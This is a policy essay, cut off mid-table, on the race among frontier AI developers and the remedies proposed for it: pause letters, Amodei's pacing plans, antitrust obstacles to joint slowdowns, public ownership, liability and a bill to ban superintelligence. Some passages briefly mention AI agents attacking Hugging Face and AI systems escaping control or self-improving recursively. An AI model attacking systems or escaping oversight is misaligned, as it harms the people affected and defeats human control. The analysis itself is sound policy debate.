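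Schmidt and his colleagues' test also has a rough equivalent for AI. If developers ignore harm to others, those with more to lose from an accident should be more careful. Google had much more to lose than OpenAI and was slower to release a chatbot, but it hurried once it felt threatened. A handful of companies is also too small a sample for a statistical test.

AI races differ greatly from climate change, though the differences don't all support the same conclusion. No country gains a special advantage by emitting the most. If Norway cuts its emissions less than it promised, Sweden loses almost nothing, although a Swedish steelmaker might lose more. An AI developer could lose much more when a rival moves faster. The other Kyoto members were willing to carry on without the United States, but that is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would slow down if one of their main rivals did not.

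On the other hand, there are few frontier developers. Sweden has about 0.13 per cent of the world's people, so it gets almost none of the benefit of its own cuts, whereas each of the three labs in Gan's model gets a third. The heads of AI companies also know one another, as the fishers of Alanya did. But overfishing mainly hurt the fishers, while most people an AI accident could harm would have no say in the companies' rules.

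Climate damage also accumulates, so governments can start with weak targets and tighten them every five years, as the Paris Agreement intends. If a single AI system could escape control permanently, there would be no chance to tighten the rules afterwards. A danger with a sharp threshold can make cooperation easier, but only if people know where the threshold is. In an experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), groups that knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent a disaster usually succeeded, while groups that knew only a range almost always failed. Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes uncontrollable, so developers are in the position of the groups that knew only a range.

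Distributive conflict explains obstruction of climate policy better than it explains a willingness to risk extinction, because extinction would kill AI's owners too. A 60-year-old oil executive will probably die before the worst of the warming, and his money can shield his grandchildren from some of it. When the harm from AI is unemployment or a hacked hospital, though, AI's owners are in much the same position as coal mine owners, and disputes over safety rules and taxes may follow the pattern of climate politics. AI's owners may have less to protect in the long run. A coal plant can run for 40 years, while data centre chips are out of date after about five, so a slowdown phased in over a few years would waste less of what AI's owners have already built. It would still destroy much of the value of shares whose price assumes rapid growth.

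In three experiments across ten large emitting countries, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger found that only unconditional pledges by a government increased support for ambitious climate policy abroad. When the head of an AI company says he would pause if all his competitors did, he is making a conditional pledge. A smaller step that he took whatever his competitors did might do more to persuade the public in other countries, though the experiments did not test whether it would persuade a rival chief executive.

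## Agreements to slow down and the left's objections

If AI developers race because none of them trusts the others to stop, the obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down together. The Future of Life Institute sought one in an open letter on 22 March 2023. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered xAI earlier that month.

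No laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow. Dario Amodei argues instead, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also had a commercial reason to carry on, since Anthropic began selling Claude the month the pause was proposed.

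The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper critical of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied nine days later. They accused the letter's organisers of spreading hype about imaginary future minds while ignoring what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and label synthetic text and images. They wrote that the race was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and that its speed was not the only thing people could choose.

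They were right that a six-month pause would not have helped the workers or returned the data, since GPT-4 would have stayed on sale. Their dismissal of future dangers looks less justified now, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, where Mitchell was working when she signed the reply. Both groups wanted governments to regulate the companies, though for different reasons.

### What the proposals of 2026 bind anyone to do

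More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so people who thought it was too early to slow down could sign too. By that evening, almost 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed, according to a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers.

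Both companies endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Their support is weak evidence of willingness to slow down, because the letter required nothing of them.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a more definite plan that would still allow companies to train new models. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

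Under the plan, each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman made the same promise within hours.

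Amodei also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He thinks the most effective method is to regulate every American frontier developer (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also proposes four levels of cooperation with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express.

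Neither government was enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight the companies promised: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement establishes no common auditor or testing method. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to The Western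 Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but as Gan pointed out, it doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

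| Proposal | Whom it binds | What had followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Anthropic had begun working with evaluators |
| Amodei's limits agreed among companies | Nobody | Officials and lawyers were disputing whether such limits needed an exemption from competition law |
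| Amodei's cooperation with China | Nobody | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents |
| White House accord | Six companies, morally but not legally | The companies had promised to meet regularly and set standards |
| Amodei's principles for a law | Nobody until Congress acts | Anthropic said it had taken first steps towards following them |

### Why the companies can't simply agree

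American antitrust law makes the most useful kind of agreement, a joint pause, the riskiest to sign. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they usually treat a pact to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever reasons the companies give. Felstead warns that a court might see a joint pause as a limit on output.

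Even a court that weighed the benefits might not accept safety as one of them. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society claimed cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition serves the public.

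Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times what they lost, so if customers proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. Friendly federal officials could not remove this risk, because customers and states can sue too.

Felstead illustrates the difficulty with a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, the other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but much higher if they all sign a contract. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would make the pact work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

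Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that, within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement, because several executives can favour the same idea without conspiring.

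Officials have been sceptical that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both, and points to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks.

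Kanter's point covers much of what the companies might do together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation that include testing each other's models, reporting incidents and sharing computers for safety work. None of these requires anyone to hold back a product, but a common speed limit does, and the 2014 policy does not settle whether such a limit is legal. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, existing laws such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which shields some joint research, offer only partial protection.

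It is also unclear how wide an exemption the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad one.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Competitors may also lobby for a law together, as the Supreme Court held in 1961 in a case about railways that had campaigned jointly for laws against their trucking rivals. So antitrust law is a good reason for Amodei and Altman not to sign a private pact, but it does not stop them from asking Congress to bind them both.

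### Whether the pact would be a cartel

In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies fear each other rather than their products. He compares a new model to a railway line. As soon as one company finishes its line, a rival opens a faster one next to it. Passengers can switch at almost no cost, so the first company has to build again. In his view, the companies can escape only by agreeing to stop competing, which would be illegal without the government's permission. He thinks talk of superintelligence might get them that permission.

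Suppose two companies each take in $70 billion a year. Each spends $30 billion on serving customers and $50 billion on a new model, which it needs only because the other company is building one. Each loses $10 billion. If they agree to stop building new models, each makes $40 billion, and their customers get nothing better than they already have.

Doctorow is therefore right that companies could profit from a slowdown, but the parties to any coordination failure profit from solving it, as the fish farmers on Alexander's lake do from their pact. A safety pact differs from an ordinary cartel in its effect on everyone else. Price fixing makes customers pay more without making anyone safer, while the farmers' pact to use filters makes the lake cleaner. A pact to slow AI development might leave customers with worse products and the public in less danger.

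Doctorow's facts suggest this cartel would struggle. He writes that free Chinese models are only about four months behind the best American ones. If only American companies stopped improving their models, their customers could soon switch to something as good and much cheaper. He infers that the companies will also want protection from China, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and on copying American models. But someone who sincerely feared a Chinese lead would also want chip controls. A campaign to stop American customers from using Chinese models, even ones that had passed the same safety tests, would be better evidence for Doctorow's view.

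A past antitrust case gives reason to distrust safety pacts among competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced smog. The companies had agreed to share their pollution research, and the government said this agreement let them avoid competing to install the devices first. They settled without admitting guilt. AI companies that wrote a common safety standard in private could likewise agree on a low one.

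The cartel objection is strongest against a waiver that lets the companies bargain privately. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest how to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The objection is weaker against a public law, because the companies would not need to negotiate with each other and legislators could forbid them to discuss prices or customers.

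### Who would gain from a law

A law could still favour the companies that ask for it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

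The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that this is not ordinary regulatory capture. In an ordinary case, established hairdressers support a licence that they already hold and that takes a newcomer a year to earn. A limit on frontier AI would bind the most advanced companies first and give slower ones time to catch up. Many of the people asking for a limit also have no product to protect, including academics who wanted a pause before any company did.

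Whether a limit protects the leader depends on how it works. Under a common ceiling on capability, a company a year behind the leader could catch up in a year. But if every company may improve only at a certain rate, that company stays a year behind. Amodei has proposed limits on the rate of progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so such a limit could preserve its lead.

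Inspection also costs small companies more relative to their revenue. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August. A start-up with sales of $100 million could not pay it. But a law can exempt start-ups that are far from the frontier. California's law on frontier AI already imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

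Regulatory capture is more dangerous in a binding rule than in a voluntary pledge, because competitors can ignore a pledge. Exemptions for small companies and a ceiling that lets others catch up would reduce the danger, and legislators could check whether the leading companies' lobbyists supported those provisions.

### Power, ownership and the choice of inspectors

In Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Tim Scott objects that a slowdown would leave the same people in charge. He compares "Pacing the Frontier" with a letter that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published four days earlier in favour of open-weight models. The open-weight signatories wanted to spread AI faster and the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories wanted the option of slowing it down, but neither group questioned whether private companies should own the most powerful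 systems or whether the public could refuse them. Scott also fears that a few companies will become indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

He is right that pacing does not change who owns AI, but it could still prevent harm, just as a speed limit prevents deaths without changing who owns the cars. People who mainly fear an AI that escapes control can support pacing and leave ownership for later, but those who mainly fear surveillance, low pay or concentrated wealth gain little from it, because the companies would go on selling the models they have.

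Amodei argues that pacing would give society more time to deliberate. But it would also give the companies more time to lobby, and more money to spend on lobbying if they no longer had to build new models so often. So a binding rule doesn't answer Scott's objection, and critics who think the owners would eventually weaken the rule have a reason to want changes in ownership as well.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, object to companies setting the terms of their own restraint. They point out that the labs would hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds against which the labs are judged. A rival company would have little reason to trust the result, and a rival government even less. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's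 diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments.

The evaluators' independence is already in dispute. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative notes that it has had funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That connection does not show bias, and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to the industry. Accenture's position is more awkward because the company it inspects pays its fee. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and they gave top ratings to many that later failed.

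A binding rule solves this only if someone other than the companies chooses the inspectors and sets the thresholds. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but lets each developer write its own, so a developer can comply with a weak one. A citizens' assembly could set stricter thresholds, but a government would have to enforce them.

### How companies kept earlier promises

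Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight commitments on safety, security and trust. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was about half the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based only on what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

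Companies have also broken promises less ambiguously. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported the following year that the team, which OpenAI had since dissolved, never received it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Most did, but xAI produced only a draft, promised a final version within three months and missed that deadline too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published the model's safety report.

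Companies kept some other promises. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American and British governments' AI safety institutes test models before release, and both institutes tested new models from each company that autumn.

The promises that companies kept took a few weeks of cooperation and brought good publicity. Keeping OpenAI's promise to its safety team would have taken scarce computers away from products. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it concluded that rivals would carry on without it. The companies that signed the White House accord will probably keep most of its terms, because audits are cheap for them and they can satisfy all the terms without delaying any model. This record gives little reason to expect them to keep a voluntary speed limit in a close race.

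### What a penalty would change

In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails because supervisors have an effect only when the government can punish the bank severely. METR can report that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it cannot fine the company.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each lab gains 1 by going fast against a careful rival and 2 by going fast against a fast one. An inspector who reports every violation but cannot punish anyone does not change these gains, so both labs still go fast. But if violators are fined and the expected fine is more than 1, a lab does better by being careful when its rival is careful. If the expected fine is more than 2, a lab does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

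The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If outsiders catch a cheat a quarter of the time, the fine has to be more than 8 to deter cheating. If embedded evaluators raise the chance to 80 per cent, a fine above 2.5 is enough. So evaluators are useful even though they can't punish anyone, as long as somebody else can.

Landemore and Tang doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They compare it to a stag hunt, in which a hunter settles for a hare only because he fears the others will abandon the hunt. If they are right, evaluators whom everyone trusted could be enough to sustain an agreement to slow down, and Karpf's objection would be much weaker. But a fine works in either game, which is an advantage because nobody knows which one the companies are playing, and it may change as the prize grows.

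A binding rule would also protect careful companies from losing business to less careful American competitors. A company that spends three extra months on tests now risks losing customers to one that doesn't, but the law could require those three months of both. This is the strongest answer to the objection that a slowdown cannot bind, and it applies whether the companies are greedy or afraid of each other. Congress would still have to pass the law, however. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so many voters' savings would suffer if a slowdown disappointed investors.

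An American law would not bind Chinese developers either. By Amodei's argument, his extra year or two has to fit within the lead over China. If that lead is only the four months that Doctorow reports, an American law could not provide a full year without Chinese cooperation. It might provide somewhat more than four months, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy.

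## Changing who owns AI and who profits from it

A law to slow AI development would leave the same people owning AI, with the same reasons to hurry once the law lapsed. Critics who blame profit for the race therefore want to change who owns the developers, how much the winner can earn, or who pays for accidents. They often defend these reforms as a fairer way to share AI's wealth, but fairer sharing can leave the race as dangerous as before. To make AI safer, a reform has to shrink the prize for winning, make developers take more account of the danger they create, or reduce the number of developers racing.

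### Half the shares for the public

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund. Sanders writes in *Public should own half of big AI companies* that the government would also get equal representation on each board and could block decisions that hurt citizens. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, cites an estimate that the stake would be worth $7 trillion. As a precedent for a tax paid in shares, it points to a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

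The tax alone would probably not slow anyone. Suppose that releasing a model six months early is worth $10 billion to a company's owners, and the added risk of an accident costs them $6 billion. Once the public owns half the shares, the private owners' gain falls to $5 billion and their cost to $3 billion, so they still profit from releasing early. The public fund does too, if it cares only about its return.

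The votes could matter more, because one fund would own half of every large developer. It would gain nothing when one company beat another, and it would lose from an accident at any of them. In Gan's model, someone who owned all three labs equally would choose the same near-halt as the common rule. Shared ownership does not always prevent competition, since Vanguard and BlackRock are among the largest shareholders in Google's parent company, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and those companies still compete fiercely. However, Sanders's directors could tell managers what to do, which index funds seldom do.

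The directors would answer to whichever government was in power. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian attack on the plan, points out that the Trump administration has already taken about 10 per cent of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. Trump has also suggested taking stakes in AI companies, and he opposes a slowdown.

A government that owned the shares would also have a reason to protect their price. If a slowdown cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 30 per cent, the public would lose $2.1 trillion. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) suggests that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cites Norway's $2 trillion oil fund as a model, but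 Norway has kept drilling despite its carbon taxes.

A state that owns companies and also regulates them has a conflict of interest. The American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it favoured promotion.

Full nationalisation could go further and merge the developers into one laboratory, reducing the number of competitors. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. They would be cheap by then, but much of the investment driving the race would be gone. Buying them now would cost more than $2 trillion and leave Google, Meta and xAI in private hands.

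### Trusts with a purpose

The economist Peter Dorman wants to end private control of AI without handing it to the government. In his Jacobin article *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), he argues that AI changes too fast for outsiders to regulate how companies train their models, so the companies need owners who pursue public aims. He proposes ownership by purpose trusts, whose trustees manage property to achieve a stated aim rather than to enrich particular people. Different trusts could pursue different aims.

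*Social Equity Funds in a Pluralist Socialism*, an earlier paper by Dorman that is not about AI, describes a similar system in detail. Each fund would have a legally binding mission and would elect its leaders by one vote per member. Members could not take any of the profits. A fund's size would depend on how many people joined it and how well its investments did. Several funds would usually own a company together and bargain over what it did.

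Such owners might be more patient than investors who want a 20 per cent annual return, and would lose less by spending a few extra months on tests. But a fund for curing diseases might want faster progress than any shareholder, while a fund for preventing accidents might welcome a deadlock. Dorman would also let successful funds grow, to discourage waste, and a fund that fell behind would lose influence, which is a milder form of the pressure on Marx's mill owner.

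Two companies have tried something close to this. On the blog EconoSpeak (2022), Dorman praised Yvon Chouinard, who gave away his clothing company, Patagonia. One environmental body received all the voting shares, about 2 per cent of the total, and another received the remaining shares and their profits, so no outside investor can press Patagonia to grow.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust too. But Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three of the lawyers who designed it, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The profits still go to investors.

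Chouinard could do without investors because making clothes does not take tens of billions of dollars a year. A frontier developer that paid no return would need funding from a very rich donor or a government. Purpose trusts are therefore a better fit for AI companies that have stopped racing than for those trying to stay in front.

### Taxing the prize

A tax slows the race only if it reduces the value of winning relative to whatever else a lab could lose. In Gan's model, a tax that took two-thirds of the prize but left a lab's ordinary business alone would cut the risk of disaster by about a third. If the tax took two-thirds of both, the ratio of the prize to the business would stay the same, so the labs would race as before.

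Who gets the money also matters. If two companies in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model cared only about profit, and the winner had to give a third of its gains to the loser, the loser would end up with half as much as the winner instead of nothing. That would halve the enmity between them, making the leader more careful. If the government kept that third instead, the loser would still get nothing and the risk would not change. However, paying the loser could attract more racers.

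*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a voluntary version, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of the world economy. Companies might accept this while nobody knows who will win, but the fate of OpenAI's profit cap is not encouraging.

Another way to limit the prize is to regulate AI like electricity. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that the left must take AI's safety risks as seriously as its threat to people's livelihoods. Utility regulators typically let a company earn a fixed percentage on the capital it has invested. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this encourages companies to overinvest. An AI company that could earn 10 per cent on its data centres would want to build more of them, so the regulator would also need the power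 to reject new ones.

### Making developers pay for accidents

Liability addresses the risks that developers impose on others. A lab that had to pay for all the harm its accidents caused would have reason to run tests that it skips when other people bear most of the damage. Officials would not need to know which tests work, and the rule would apply even if rival labs did not agree to it.

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Dorman notes that limited liability lets people keep the rewards of a gamble and leave society with the worst losses. Suppose a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so it has reason to count at most $1 billion of the expected cost.

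The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages after small accidents that could have been much worse. If the same model also has a one in ten chance of a minor escape, extra damages of $90 billion would add the missing $9 billion to the company's expected costs.

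If the escape itself did only $100 million of damage, the penalty would be 900 times the harm. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional, so legislators would probably have to impose the penalty in another form, such as a fine. A penalty this large would also give a company a strong reason to hide its accidents, so this scheme would need outside evaluators as much as a speed limit would.

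Another solution, used in American nuclear law, is to make companies share the cost of each other's accidents. If a reactor accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every other operator has to contribute. This gives operators a stake in one another's safety, and after Three Mile Island they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. A similar pool would give AI companies a reason to worry about their rivals' tests. But the same law caps the industry's total bill, so the public bears the largest losses, and no form of liability can make anyone pay for human extinction.

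### Unions and the state

Unions could reduce the profit from winning the AI race, because so much of it comes from replacing workers. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing AI companies, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that customers will pay less for software that helps their staff than for software that lets them cut staff. In 2023, after a strike of almost five months, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract in which the studios agreed not to treat AI-generated text as a writer's work and not to make writers use AI. If most industries had similar contracts, investors would have less reason to fund rushed AI development.

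Unions also have experience bargaining over danger. Morantz (2013) found that unionised underground coal mines in the United States had substantially fewer serious injuries and deaths than other mines. Unlike mining accidents, which kill the miners themselves, AI accidents will mostly harm people outside the company.

Some AI workers have used collective pressure to protect people outside their companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but Palantir took over much of the work. The World Socialist Web Site (2026) claims that Anthropic's Claude, inside Palantir's Maven system, generated more than 1,000 bombing targets on the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

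The case for combining unions with regulation is that staff can report dangers inspectors would miss and refuse unsafe work, while the law keeps their employer from losing business to companies without unions. Union members can also vote and strike to persuade governments to pass such laws. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) describes workers whose jobs AI threatens as perhaps the largest stakeholders in AI's future, and warns that public ownership can leave elites in control.

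Unions may not have long to act. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that losing jobs to AI will make workers harder to organise just as they need unions more. Not all unions want a slower race, since construction workers earn good money building data centres.

Even strong unions have struggled to change who owns companies. In 1975 the Swedish union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed putting 20 per cent of profits into funds that unions would control, until the funds owned most of Swedish industry. By Dorman's account, politicians accepted a much weaker version of the plan, and after a decade its funds owned only 2.6 per cent of the value of listed companies. The government then closed the funds.

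### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders's other proposal would not change who owns AI. He and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train or modify these systems during the pause. If the final law had no exceptions, this might stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a fault.

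After the pause, developers would need a federal charter, and the government would have to approve each advanced model before release. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the bill would also ban AI that builds AI. Companies that broke the law could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology to be destroyed, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

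*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The ban would therefore outlaw what OpenAI calls AGI, the company's stated goal, and remove much of the reward for racing as well as the danger.

The bill's supporters describe its purpose in anti-corporate language. In the press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders refuses to let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" write their own rules. But the remedy comes from the coordination account, because the bill binds every developer at once and commits the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center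 Moratorium Act*, a release from Sanders's Senate office about an earlier bill to halt new data centres, cited Hassabis and Amodei saying they would favour slowing down if others did.

Sanders's two plans are in tension because the public fund would own trillions of dollars of shares whose price depends partly on the prospect of superintelligence, which his other bill would outlaw. If the government passed the ban first, it would get the fund more cheaply and have less reason to regret the ban.

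Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In early December both versions were still in committee. They will expire with the current Congress in January, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation then. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He told the United Nations in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation.

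### When the owner is a state with rivals

If the United States nationalised all its frontier AI developers, they would still be competing with Chinese developers, and Chinese officials might reasonably treat an AI programme run directly by a rival government as a weapons project.

America has tried public ownership of a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of the country's nuclear materials and the plants that produced them. The United States had about ten atomic bombs that year, some 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. Also in 1946, America proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let America keep its bombs until the controls were working.

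Some of Sanders's critics on the left make a similar objection. According to the World Socialist Web Site, his fund would not restrain the military use of AI. The economist Cecilia Rikap considers national ownership too narrow because people all over the world produced the knowledge that AI companies use. In *Yapay zekâ insanlığın bir ürünüdür*, a Turkish translation of her Jacobin essay, she calls for international democratic control and considers a public fund worthwhile only as part of that strategy. The failure of the 1946 plan suggests that international control would be hard to achieve.

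Defenders of public ownership can reply that ending the race at home would give a country more room to be careful in the race with foreign developers. Suppose that American companies are a month apart and the best Chinese developer is four months behind. Merging the American companies would quadruple the leader's lead, so in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader would be safer unless its enmity also rose fourfold. No one knows how much enmity would rise. China might also speed up in response, which would shrink the lead.

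A government can stop a programme it owns more easily than one that belongs to shareholders. When Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, he had no investors to compensate and no share price to protect. But the Soviet Union expanded its own programme afterwards, a risk Nixon could accept partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons. With public ownership, a country still needs a treaty and inspections to know whether its rivals have stopped.

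### Which remedies survive a wrong diagnosis

The table shows whether each remedy would slow the race if only one of the three accounts were true. A binding speed limit and a ban would work under all of them, because they restrain a developer whatever its motive. Whether the other remedies would work depends more on which account is true, though several would help under more than one.

| Remedy | What it acts on | If mistrust drives the race | If profit drives it | If belief and rivalry drive it |
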